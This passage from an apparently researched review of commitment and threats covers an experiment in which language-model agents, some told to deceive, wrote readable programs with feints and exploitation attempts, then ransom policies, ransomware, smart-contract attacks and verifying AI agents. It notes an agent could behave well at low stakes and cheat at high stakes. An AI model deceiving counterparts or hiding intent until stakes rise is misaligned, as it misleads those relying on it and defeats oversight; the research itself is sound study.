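The researchers looked at misleading code in a second experiment, in which agents wrote programs for each other to read. All the agents used Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025. Some were told to maximise their own payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception wherever it helped. Each pair played ten rounds, and the researchers repeated this ten times. In every round, each agent submitted a program that could read the other's code, and the two programs played a ten-move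 game. Before writing its next program, each agent saw the code its opponent had just used.

The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 by taking a coin of its own colour, but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of that colour. The coin game is a useful check because models' training text contains many well-known strategies for the prisoner's dilemma and far fewer for collecting coins.

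The instructions shaped the programs in both games. Agents told to avoid deception wrote mostly defences against exploitation and copied their opponents' approaches most often. Agents told to deceive attempted exploitation most often, and only they used feints. Those told only to maximise their payoff mixed attack and defence. The deceptive agents did not earn substantially more than their opponents.

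Readable code may make deception harder to profit from, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect because it had no comparison with hidden code. The agents could also replace their programs after every round, so each commitment lasted only ten moves. An agent that discovered a trick in its opponent's code could protect itself in the next round, but that would be too late if a single encounter decided the outcome.

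## Field evidence from policies of refusing ransom

A government that announces it will never pay ransom is probably the closest real counterpart to a target that binds itself to refuse. In the threat game, a target that binds itself visibly and early enough loses nothing by doing so, because nobody threatens it. Refusals of kidnappers and, more recently, computer criminals show how far this holds when lives or millions of dollars are at stake. One difference from the game is that when a government refuses a kidnapper, it is the hostage who suffers.

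### No-concessions policies

The American policy of refusing concessions began with an answer at a press conference. In March 1973, the group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. When a reporter asked about this, President Nixon said that the government would not give in to blackmail. The gunmen killed both Americans and a Belgian official hours after news of his answer reached the region. Jenkins (2018) describes how this answer became general policy in a RAND Corporation study, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* Britain also refuses concessions.

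The American commitment binds only the government. Families and employers can pay, and Washington has let other governments release prisoners to free Americans. It also broke its own rule in the 1980s, when it secretly sold arms to Iran in return for help in freeing hostages in Lebanon. While the sales continued and hostages were being released, the kidnappers took more people, which gave them more hostages to trade.

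Most European governments officially deny paying ransoms. But *Four Myths About Ransoms* cites a 2014 finding by *New York Times* reporters that these governments had secretly helped al-Qaeda and its direct affiliates collect at least $125 million. Such secrecy hides payments from voters and allies, but the kidnappers still know they were paid.

### Do concessions bring more kidnappings?

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, estimated how kidnappers' successes affect the number of later kidnappings. They compared the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union, and with ten countries that reportedly pay, including France, Germany and Italy. Jenkins gives their figures for how often captors won concessions:

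| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1 per cent | 10.7 per cent |
| British | 10.9 per cent | 10.4 per cent |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8 per cent | 21.1 per cent |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2 per cent | 23.8 per cent |

Before 2001, captors won concessions for Americans more often than for citizens of the ten ransom-paying countries. Jenkins thinks the secret arms sales and concessions by other governments may explain this.

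The model treats the number of kidnappings in a period as a random count around an average rate, which depends partly on how often earlier kidnappers got what they wanted. This relationship can shift at dates estimated from the data. For 2001–2013, Brandt and colleagues found that kidnappers' successes encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978–2013, the estimate was 26 to 57 per cent. Two of the same researchers, Brandt and Sandler, had also found in *Hostage taking* (2009) that past concessions strongly affected later kidnappings.

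Sandler said in a university press release, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), that Americans would be the top target whatever their government did, but that paying ransoms would make matters worse.

Jenkins doubts that refusing ransom deters kidnapping. A database of terrorist incidents lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans, so the United States and Britain, the two countries that most clearly refuse to pay, top the list. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, from the Washington think tank New America, also finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage.

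A policy of refusing ransom may fail to deter kidnappers because they don't know about it or don't believe it. Jenkins thinks the most important reason is that they often don't care. A gang that wants money from a hostage's employer can ignore the US government's policy. A group that wants publicity gets it whether or not anyone pays. If the group gains from killing a hostage on video, refusing can't deter it, just as refusing can't deter someone who warns of an action they would take anyway.

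The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Jenkins thinks concessions probably encourage kidnapping, and he considers the evidence for this stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it. In 1969, Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. The next year, it released 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. Uruguay refused such demands, but kidnappings continued there too. The studies also looked for different effects, and a policy can prevent an increase in kidnappings without causing a fall. Jenkins looked for a fall in kidnappings of Americans, or for fewer kidnappings of Americans than of other nationalities. Brandt and colleagues asked whether there would have been more kidnappings if captors had succeeded more often.

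Nobody can count the kidnappings a policy deterred, so any estimate depends on a model. A group that controls territory may win more concessions because it can hold hostages for longer, and may also take more hostages because more foreigners are within its reach. Concessions would then predict later kidnappings even if they didn't cause them. Jenkins mentions evidence that al-Qaeda took a number of its victims in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier targets than Americans or Britons. His own comparison between nationalities has a similar weakness because it doesn't adjust for how many people of each nationality were in dangerous places.

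Even a large change over time is hard to interpret. In Jenkins's figures, kidnappings of Americans fell from 118 in the 1990s, with one year's data missing, to 48 in the 2000s, though he sees no noticeable decline. Over roughly the same period, the share of cases with concessions halved. But most of the 1990s kidnappings were for cash in Latin America, where families and companies usually paid, so US government policy may have had little to do with the fall.

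The policies also differed less in practice than on paper. Captors won concessions in 10.7 per cent of American cases after 2001 and in 23.8 per cent of cases from the ten paying countries. The refusal threshold from the threat game implies that a kidnapper who knew these rates and wanted only concessions would kidnap people from the paying countries but not Americans if his gain from success was between about 3 and 8 times his loss from failure. Above that range, he would kidnap both.

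### Kidnappers who turned to families and companies

Argentina's government refused kidnappers' demands in the early 1970s, and guerrillas began to kidnap company executives instead. Their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. When foreign companies withdrew their expatriate staff, the guerrillas took local employees. Jenkins suggests that the government's refusal may have diverted kidnappers instead of deterring them. He considers catching kidnappers and destroying their organisations the most effective way to reduce kidnapping. Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, so killing terrorists may not be enough.

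One response to diversion is to bind the families too. Under a 1991 Italian law, the authorities freeze the assets of a kidnap victim's close relatives. The freeze resembles a physical commitment, because it removes the means to pay instead of penalising payment afterwards. Kidnappers can know about the law because it is public, but relatives may still find money through friends or abroad.

Jenkins writes that Italy and Colombia both outlawed ransom payments for a time, "with little apparent effect". He warns that such laws may only drive negotiations underground and turn grieving relatives into criminals. The laws also make kidnapping statistics less reliable, because a family that means to pay has a reason not to tell the police. Recorded kidnappings could fall even if kidnappers were as active as before.

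### What refusal costs the hostages

New America reports that jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of their hostages from the European Union, compared with 33 per cent of Britons and 25 per cent of Americans. Captors murdered 90 Western hostages between 2001 and 2016, 41 of them American. New America also reports that of 15 Americans held by the Islamic State or its close allies, 14 were murdered or died in captivity, while 14 of 16 continental Europeans were released.

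The policy may not explain all of this difference, because jihadist groups were especially hostile to the United States. But in a 2015 study for the West Point military academy, which Jenkins discusses, Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton point out that these groups viewed France similarly, and French hostages were released much more often.

Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of other Western ones. If refusing to pay explains that whole difference, and also prevents an 87 per cent increase in kidnappings (the top of Brandt and colleagues' range), then the policy more than doubles the deaths. For every 100 Americans taken under it, 47 die. If the government paid, kidnappers would take 187 and kill about 22. With the same increase in kidnappings, refusing to pay would reduce deaths only if captors would have killed more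 than a quarter of their American hostages even with ransoms on offer.

This rough calculation leaves out the people whom terrorists kill with ransom money, and denying terrorists that money has become a main purpose of the American policy. The calculation also shows how the policy differs from the threat game, where the same target gains from deterrence and suffers when it fails. Under the policy, the people who gain are travellers who are not kidnapped, while the people who are harmed are the hostages.

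### Ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for unlocking them. Many gangs also steal data and threaten to publish it, and some now skip the encryption.

Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found that 28 per cent of ransomware victims paid in 2025, its lowest figure so far (The Record, *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*). Coveware, which helps victims respond to attacks, says that fewer than one in four incidents now ends in payment (Help Net Security, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, 2026).

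The security company Sophos reports a much higher payment rate than Chainalysis's 28 per cent, but only for victims whose data was encrypted. In its 2026 survey, just over half of the large organisations in that group paid and recovered data, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (2026). Attackers encrypted data in more than half of the incidents, so the survey implies that at least a quarter of all victims paid, which is compatible with Chainalysis's figure.

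Total ransomware payments hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. Chainalysis traced about $820 million for 2025 and expects the figure to reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, which it later raised to $892 million. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports a fall of 8 per cent because it compares the first estimate for 2025 with the revised one for 2024.

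The security company Check Point counted 2,830 victims named on ransomware gangs' websites in the third quarter of 2026, the most on record. Such lists are a poor measure of attacks. Gangs use them to pressure victims who haven't paid, so the lists can grow simply because more victims refuse. The research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks in the same quarter, but the targeted organisations had confirmed only 247, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026).

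Unsurprisingly, attacks continue even when most victims refuse to pay. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) gives an average payment of about $1 million for the third quarter. If one attack in five brings in that much, an attack earns about $200,000 on average, and the gang profits unless the attack costs more. Together, the victims act like a single target that gives in often enough to keep threats profitable.

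### Promises that gangs don't keep

Most victims who refuse to pay have made no binding commitment to do so. Many can restore their files from backups, and Coveware says they have also learned that paying to keep stolen data private does little good. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) recounts that when police took down the gang LockBit in 2024, they found data it had promised to delete. In 2026, the South African technology company MIP Holdings paid a gang to delete stolen data, and the gang later began to extort MIP's clients.

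Publishing stolen data requires almost no effort and makes later victims take the gang seriously, so the gang's threat to publish is credible without any commitment device. However, its promise to delete the data isn't credible, because nobody can check whether a copy remains.

Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25 per cent of victims paid in an early mass data theft in 2021. By the second quarter of 2026, only 15 per cent of Coveware's clients paid when attackers had stolen data without encrypting anything, though the rate rose slightly in the next quarter. These figures are good evidence that victims stop paying when they no longer trust the attackers' promises, but they provide little evidence about whether a binding refusal deters attacks.

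Some victims publicly refuse to pay and suffer for it. The state government of Berlin rejected a demand for about $2.3 million in 2026, and the gang published more than 5 terabytes of data, including the personal information of citizens, who had no say in the decision. Others pay in secret, partly because they are paying to keep the attack quiet. Internal chats leaked from the Silent Ransom Group, which extorts law firms, included the names of several victims who had paid for this reason.

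Gangs may also respond to refusals with harsher threats. Coveware expects some to return to simpler ways of causing damage, because data theft alone has become a less reliable source of income. Sophos found that the share of attacks on large organisations that ended in encryption rose in 2026 after falling for two years.

### Bans on paying

The British government has a policy of not paying ransoms and plans to legally require others to refuse too. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, published on 3 December 2026, describes the planned ban, which would cover public bodies such as hospitals, schools and councils, and operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. Ministers intend to put the ban in a National Security Bill but have not given a timetable or explained how they would enforce it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's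 *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*.

Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* reports that organisations could face fines or other sanctions for paying. A fine works like the penalty in Schelling's house sale, but it deters payment only if it is large enough. Suppose an attack would cost a hospital £10 million in disruption and the gang asks for £1 million. The hospital still gains by paying unless it expects a fine of more than £9 million, and it will expect less if it thinks it can keep the payment secret. A government may also be reluctant to fine a hospital that paid to protect its patients, and a gang that foresees this will doubt that the ban will be enforced.

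Attackers may not notice the ban. At a workshop held in early 2025 by RUSI, a British defence think tank, some participants thought it was unlikely to reduce attacks much, because most attackers are opportunistic and don't pick out Britain. They added that British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world total, as Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) reports. Gangs that do notice could switch to private companies, which could still pay, though medium and large businesses would have to report attacks within 72 hours and tell the authorities if they paid.

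Two American states already have narrower bans. In 2021, North Carolina prohibited state agencies and local governments from paying or communicating with attackers who had encrypted their data. In 2022, Florida prohibited state agencies, counties and municipalities from paying. There seems to be no careful evaluation of either law. A useful one would compare attacks on public bodies in these states with attacks on similar bodies elsewhere, before and after the bans. It would need to include attacks that were not made public, because a town that pays illegally has a reason to hide the attack, while one that refuses is more likely to be named on a gang's website.

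The British plan could also make its own effects harder to measure. If the ban and the duty to report begin together, recorded attacks on private companies will probably rise even if no gang has changed its targets.

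## Software commitments in use

A ban on paying ransoms depends on a government's willingness to fine a hospital that pays. Software can enforce a commitment without such a decision, because a program can hold the money and release it only on conditions fixed in advance. The theorems on commitment assume that others can see a commitment, that nobody can undo it, and that it covers everything the agent might do. Some existing software nearly meets the first two assumptions, but the third is much harder to meet.

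### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can usually read the program, and its author can't control it after publishing it. A simple one works in three steps:

1. The parties send deposits to the program.
2. The program waits for a condition that it can check, such as a date or the arrival of a particular file.
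3. It then pays out the deposits, or keeps them from whoever broke the rules.

Schelling's house buyer could have locked his $5,000 in such a program, and the seller would have had no third party to bribe. But someone would have had to report the price of the house to the program.

In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023), Landis and Schwartzbach analysed a contract for selling digital files that Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari proposed in 2019. Suppose a file costs 10 and is worth 16 to the buyer. The seller publishes a short code computed from the file and deposits 4. The buyer deposits 14, the price plus 4, and the seller submits a file. If the buyer accepts it, the buyer gets 4 back and the seller gets 14. If the buyer disputes it, the contract's program checks the file against the code and pays 14 to whichever side was right and nothing to the other.

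Payoffs are listed as (seller, buyer), leaving out what the file is worth to the seller.

| | Buyer accepts | Buyer disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Seller submits the right file | (10, 6) | (10, 2) |
| Seller submits a wrong file | (10, −10) | (−4, 0) |

Because of the deposits, the buyer does best by accepting the right file and disputing a wrong one. The seller therefore does best by submitting the right file, and no court is needed to enforce the sale.

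### Contracts that punish

This changes if both sides can publish further contracts and the seller goes first. The seller binds itself to submit a wrong file unless the buyer binds itself to dispute the right one. The buyer gets 0 by refusing and 2 by giving in, so it disputes a file it knows is correct and loses its deposit. The seller gets 10, the same as in an honest sale, so Landis and Schwartzbach have to assume that an indifferent seller prefers to hurt the buyer. A greedier seller might use the same threat to demand a side payment of almost 6.

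The buyer is exposed to this attack only if it can also make binding commitments. The seller submits the file before the buyer responds, so the seller's threat can depend only on what the buyer has already committed to. A buyer that can't commit will accept the right file when it arrives, and the seller knows this.

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when the players can publish commitments, in any order. Their simplest example of a game that isn't resilient works like the threat game. One player owns a coin, and another can start a nuclear war after seeing whether it receives the coin. Without commitments, the owner keeps the coin and gets 1, while the other player gets 0. If the other player can bind itself to start a war unless it receives the coin, these payoffs are reversed. The underlying model comes from *Game theory on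 the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021), which shows that giving one player a smart contract is equivalent to making it the leader.

Another escrow contract passes the test by sending disputes to an outside judge who is wrong less than half the time. A seller who forced the buyer to make a false dispute would risk losing the case, so the seller has no reason to try. In the simplified version of the first contract described here, a deposit of 6 or more would also stop the attack. But in the original design the seller can also submit garbage, and the threat then works whatever the size of the deposit.

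Testing for resilience is quick when there are two players and each sees the other's moves. With more players it is NP-hard in general, even if only one of them can commit. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that a game that resists these attacks when everyone can commit also resists them when fewer players can, so a designer whose game passes the test for all players doesn't need to test smaller groups.

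### An attack on an auction

In *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023), Landis and Schwartzbach show how bidders could use contracts against a seller. Suppose two identical items go to the two highest bidders, who pay what they bid. Three bidders value an item at 30, 50 and 70, and all three know these values. Ordinarily the top two each bid just over 30.

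The highest bidder could instead publish a contract to bid almost nothing if the other two bind themselves to bid even less, and to bid normally otherwise. It then gets one item nearly free, and each of the others has an even chance of getting the second.

| | Bidder who values an item at 30 | At 50 | At 70 | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contracts | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| The highest bidder commits first | 15 | 25 | 70 | almost 0 |
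| The lowest bidder commits first | 30 | 25 | 35 | almost 0 |

When the highest bidder leads, all three bidders gain at the seller's expense. When the lowest bidder leads, it has to make a real threat, which is to bid just over 50 for an item worth 30 to it. The highest bidder would then have to pay more than 50 to win, leaving it less than 20, so it settles for an even chance of getting the item free. That chance is worth 35 to it, compared with the 40 it would have had without any contracts.

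Blockchains sell space for transactions in a similar way. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that the fee system of Ethereum, a large blockchain, has this weakness in theory when bidders value the space about equally. The attack works even if a sizeable minority of bidders don't notice it. But they assume that bidders know one another's values and can all respond to one another's contracts in time. Ethereum also charges a base fee, which it destroys, so the people who assemble the blocks would lose only the tips that users add.

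*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) describes a more extreme case, in which several vendors compete to sell to one buyer. The first vendor to commit publishes a contract whose price depends on everyone else's commitments. In one equilibrium, that vendor takes the whole gain of 1 and leaves the buyer and the other vendors with 0.

### Theoretical attacks and real losses

Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that contracts already in use may be vulnerable, but their evidence is proofs about simplified models, and they report no actual attack. *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance* (2024) also calls earlier attacks of this kind theoretical. It adds another, in which the people who supply an exchange's funds use a contract, and the possibility of copying the exchange's software, against those who set its fees. A real attack would probably leave a readable contract on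 the ledger, where researchers could look for it, but none of these papers describes such a search.

The documented losses come from a different weakness. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that whoever assembles a block sees users' transactions before they take effect and chooses their order. Suppose a token's price is $100 and a trader places an order to buy it at any price up to $105. Someone who sees the order can buy first, wait for the order to push the price up, then sell at a profit. Committing first is usually an advantage, but here it lets the observer exploit the trader. Sun and colleagues also cite incidents in which attackers caused a loss of $20 million by exploiting uneven payoffs in commitments.

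They describe several other ways a commitment can fail even though the program runs exactly as written:

- An agent can flood the network so that others' commitments don't arrive in time.
- It can feed the program false information about the world.
- It can bribe whoever vouches for its software, if nobody else is able to check.

Cryptography can prove that a particular AI model produced a particular answer, so nobody has to vouch for it. In 2023, producing such a proof made a model the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, run 10 to 20 times more slowly. Most systems therefore relied on catching and penalising cheats, which fails when a cheat gains more from one breach than the penalty takes away.

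### Hardware that proves what it runs

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip also gives outsiders cryptographic evidence of which program is running there, a process called remote attestation. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, report that this slows AI models by at most 7 per cent on Nvidia's Hopper chips, so the overhead is far lower than that of a full cryptographic proof. But it is less secure than such a proof. Researchers have extracted secrets from sealed areas by measuring, for example, how long the chip takes to fetch data.

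Sealed hardware also lets an agent commit to forgetting. A buyer usually wants to inspect information before paying for it, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. An AI agent in a sealed area could inspect the information and then either buy it or delete it.

Forgetting can also strengthen a bargaining position. In Schlegel and Sun's example, a carpet seller asks for $10,000 and a buyer offers $4,000. Either might be too stubborn ever to give way, so normally each wastes time waiting for the other to do so. If the buyer visibly arranges to keep forgetting how long the haggling has lasted, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer never gives way and the seller accepts $4,000.

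A shop can profit at its customers' expense by committing to forget them. Suppose a customer visits on two days and would pay up to the same amount each day, equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. A shop that remembers him charges $30 on the first day, then $60 on the second if he bought and $30 if he didn't. Since he expects this, he buys on the first day only if the item is worth at least $60 to him. The shop earns an average of $45 over the two days. If it commits to forgetting him, it charges $50 each day and earns an average of $50, while his average gain falls from $32.50 to $25.

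Victims of extortion may benefit if they all forget what happened to earlier victims. Schlegel and Sun imagine a gang that kills anyone who offers too little, in order to frighten later victims. A single victim who forgets the killings gains nothing, because the gang still wants to frighten the others. If all of them visibly forget, the gang can no longer build a reputation and accepts low offers. This works only if the gang kills for the sake of its reputation and nobody reminds the victims.

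### Contracts that check every action

Smart contracts mostly control money on a ledger. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to bind what an AI agent does elsewhere, such as booking hotels or sending documents. The agent works inside a sealed program called the Airlock. For each action, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock carries out the action only after checking that the proof is correct.

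In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip and a visa. The agent may spend at most €2,000, book only hotels rated 7 or higher, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating of 7 or higher. It also blocks an attempt to send the passport to an address from a fraudulent email. Once the agent proves that it has finished the job, the Airlock pays the agency €300 without asking the family. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

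Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the limits hold even if the agent is malicious, and have published code and machine-checked proofs. The guarantee depends on accurate descriptions of what each tool does and on a contract that matches what the parties want. The hotel ratings come from an AI model that both sides chose beforehand, so the contract can't protect the family from that model's mistakes. The design so far covers one agent under one contract.

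### What an AI agent could show

An agent that wants others to believe its commitments could show them its code, its weights, its training or its record. Weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, and they largely determine how it behaves.

Leskelä notes that in early discussions of AI safety, people often assumed that advanced systems would have elegant designs that others could read. Others can learn little from a modern system's code, because most of the behaviour depends on the weights. Sealed hardware could prove which weights an agent is using, but nobody can yet tell what it will do by reading them. Leskelä points out that biologists still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm whose nervous system has only 302 cells, even though they have a map of the connections. Capable AI systems might eventually redesign themselves to be easier to read if this brought them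 better deals.

Training could be easier to show, since a principal could train a delegate for one negotiation while the other side watched. But carrying out the agreement afterwards may require a more capable agent whose training nobody observed. An agent's record of good behavior is easy to check, but an agent that plans to cheat when the stakes are high has good reason to behave well while they are low.

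Agents that can't judge one another might pay for a more capable system to do so. Leskelä suggests that they could build this arbitrator together so that none of them could secretly bias it, although it might cost more than the agreements were worth. Trust might also pass along a chain. If two agents can't read each other but both trust a third, the third can vouch for each to the other.

All of these methods concern the agent that others inspect. Leskelä warns that an agent may have started other processes before the inspection. Suppose a company proves that its negotiating agent will never pay a ransom. The company may have a second agent with access to its bank account, or a manager who can pay by hand. The proof is correct, but a threatener that suspects the company has another way to pay will still make its threat. To show that nobody else can pay on its behalf, the company would have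 to account for all its money and everyone who might lend it more.

A company can make a promise to pay credible by locking the money in a contract, because others need only check that the money is there. A promise never to pay, which is what a target of threats needs, is harder to make credible with software.

Leskelä observes that many ways of proving one's intentions need the other side's help, and a target has little reason to help someone prove a threat. A family would willingly inspect the Airlock before hiring a travel agent, but not to confirm that a kidnapper is serious. Simple automatic devices are an exception, because a target can understand them without much effort. One such device could be a short public contract that destroys the threatener's deposit unless the threat is carried out, if the contract had a way to detect whether it had been.

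### Choosing an AI with built-in rules

People may also bind themselves by choosing which AI acts for them. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model a population that plays the prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. Each person chooses either an AI that can only cooperate or one that can also defect, and sees their partner's choice before acting. Some people are selfish. The others, called conditional cooperators, value mutual cooperation for its own sake and cooperate if they think their partner is likely enough to cooperate too.

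With the usual payoffs (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, or 5 and 0), suppose conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at an extra 3. If they make up less than half of the population and no AI is available, everyone defects and gets 1. Rule-bound AI lets some of them cooperate once they make up more than a sixth. If they make up a quarter, 40 per cent of them choose the rule-bound AI in equilibrium, with these results:

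| | Average payoff | Including the extra value of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator with a rule-bound AI | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Conditional cooperator with an unbound AI | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Selfish person with an unbound AI | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Everyone is better off by their own standards than without AI. But people who bind themselves earn less than the payoff of 1 they would have earned before. Selfish people earn the most because they can defect against an AI that can't defect in return.

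Ao and Wu then assume that whichever type earns more gradually becomes more common. The share of conditional cooperators falls towards one sixth, and eventually nobody chooses the rule-bound AI. If people can see each other's AI only 80 per cent of the time, the share stops falling at about 21 per cent, because fewer people choose a rule that others can't see. If the rules fail 10 per cent of the time, the share falls further, to about 15.5 per cent, because users find an AI more attractive when it can occasionally defect. These results are theorems about an imagined population, and Ao and Wu offer no data on whether people's preferences change this way.

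Today's systems are still some way from what the model assumes. Ao and Wu mention the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard under which an AI agent publishes a card with its provider, version and capabilities, but the card doesn't certify which rules bind the agent.

The rule-bound AI in the model is easy to exploit because it cooperates with everyone. Tennenholtz's program avoids this by cooperating only with copies of itself. Ao and Wu get a similar effect by letting people walk away after seeing the other side's AI, provided that walking away is better than being exploited but worse than mutual cooperation. In one equilibrium, even selfish people choose the rule-bound AI, because nobody will deal with them otherwise, and everyone earns 3. In other equilibria, selfish people still earn more than conditional cooperators, and the model doesn't determine which kind of equilibrium will occur.
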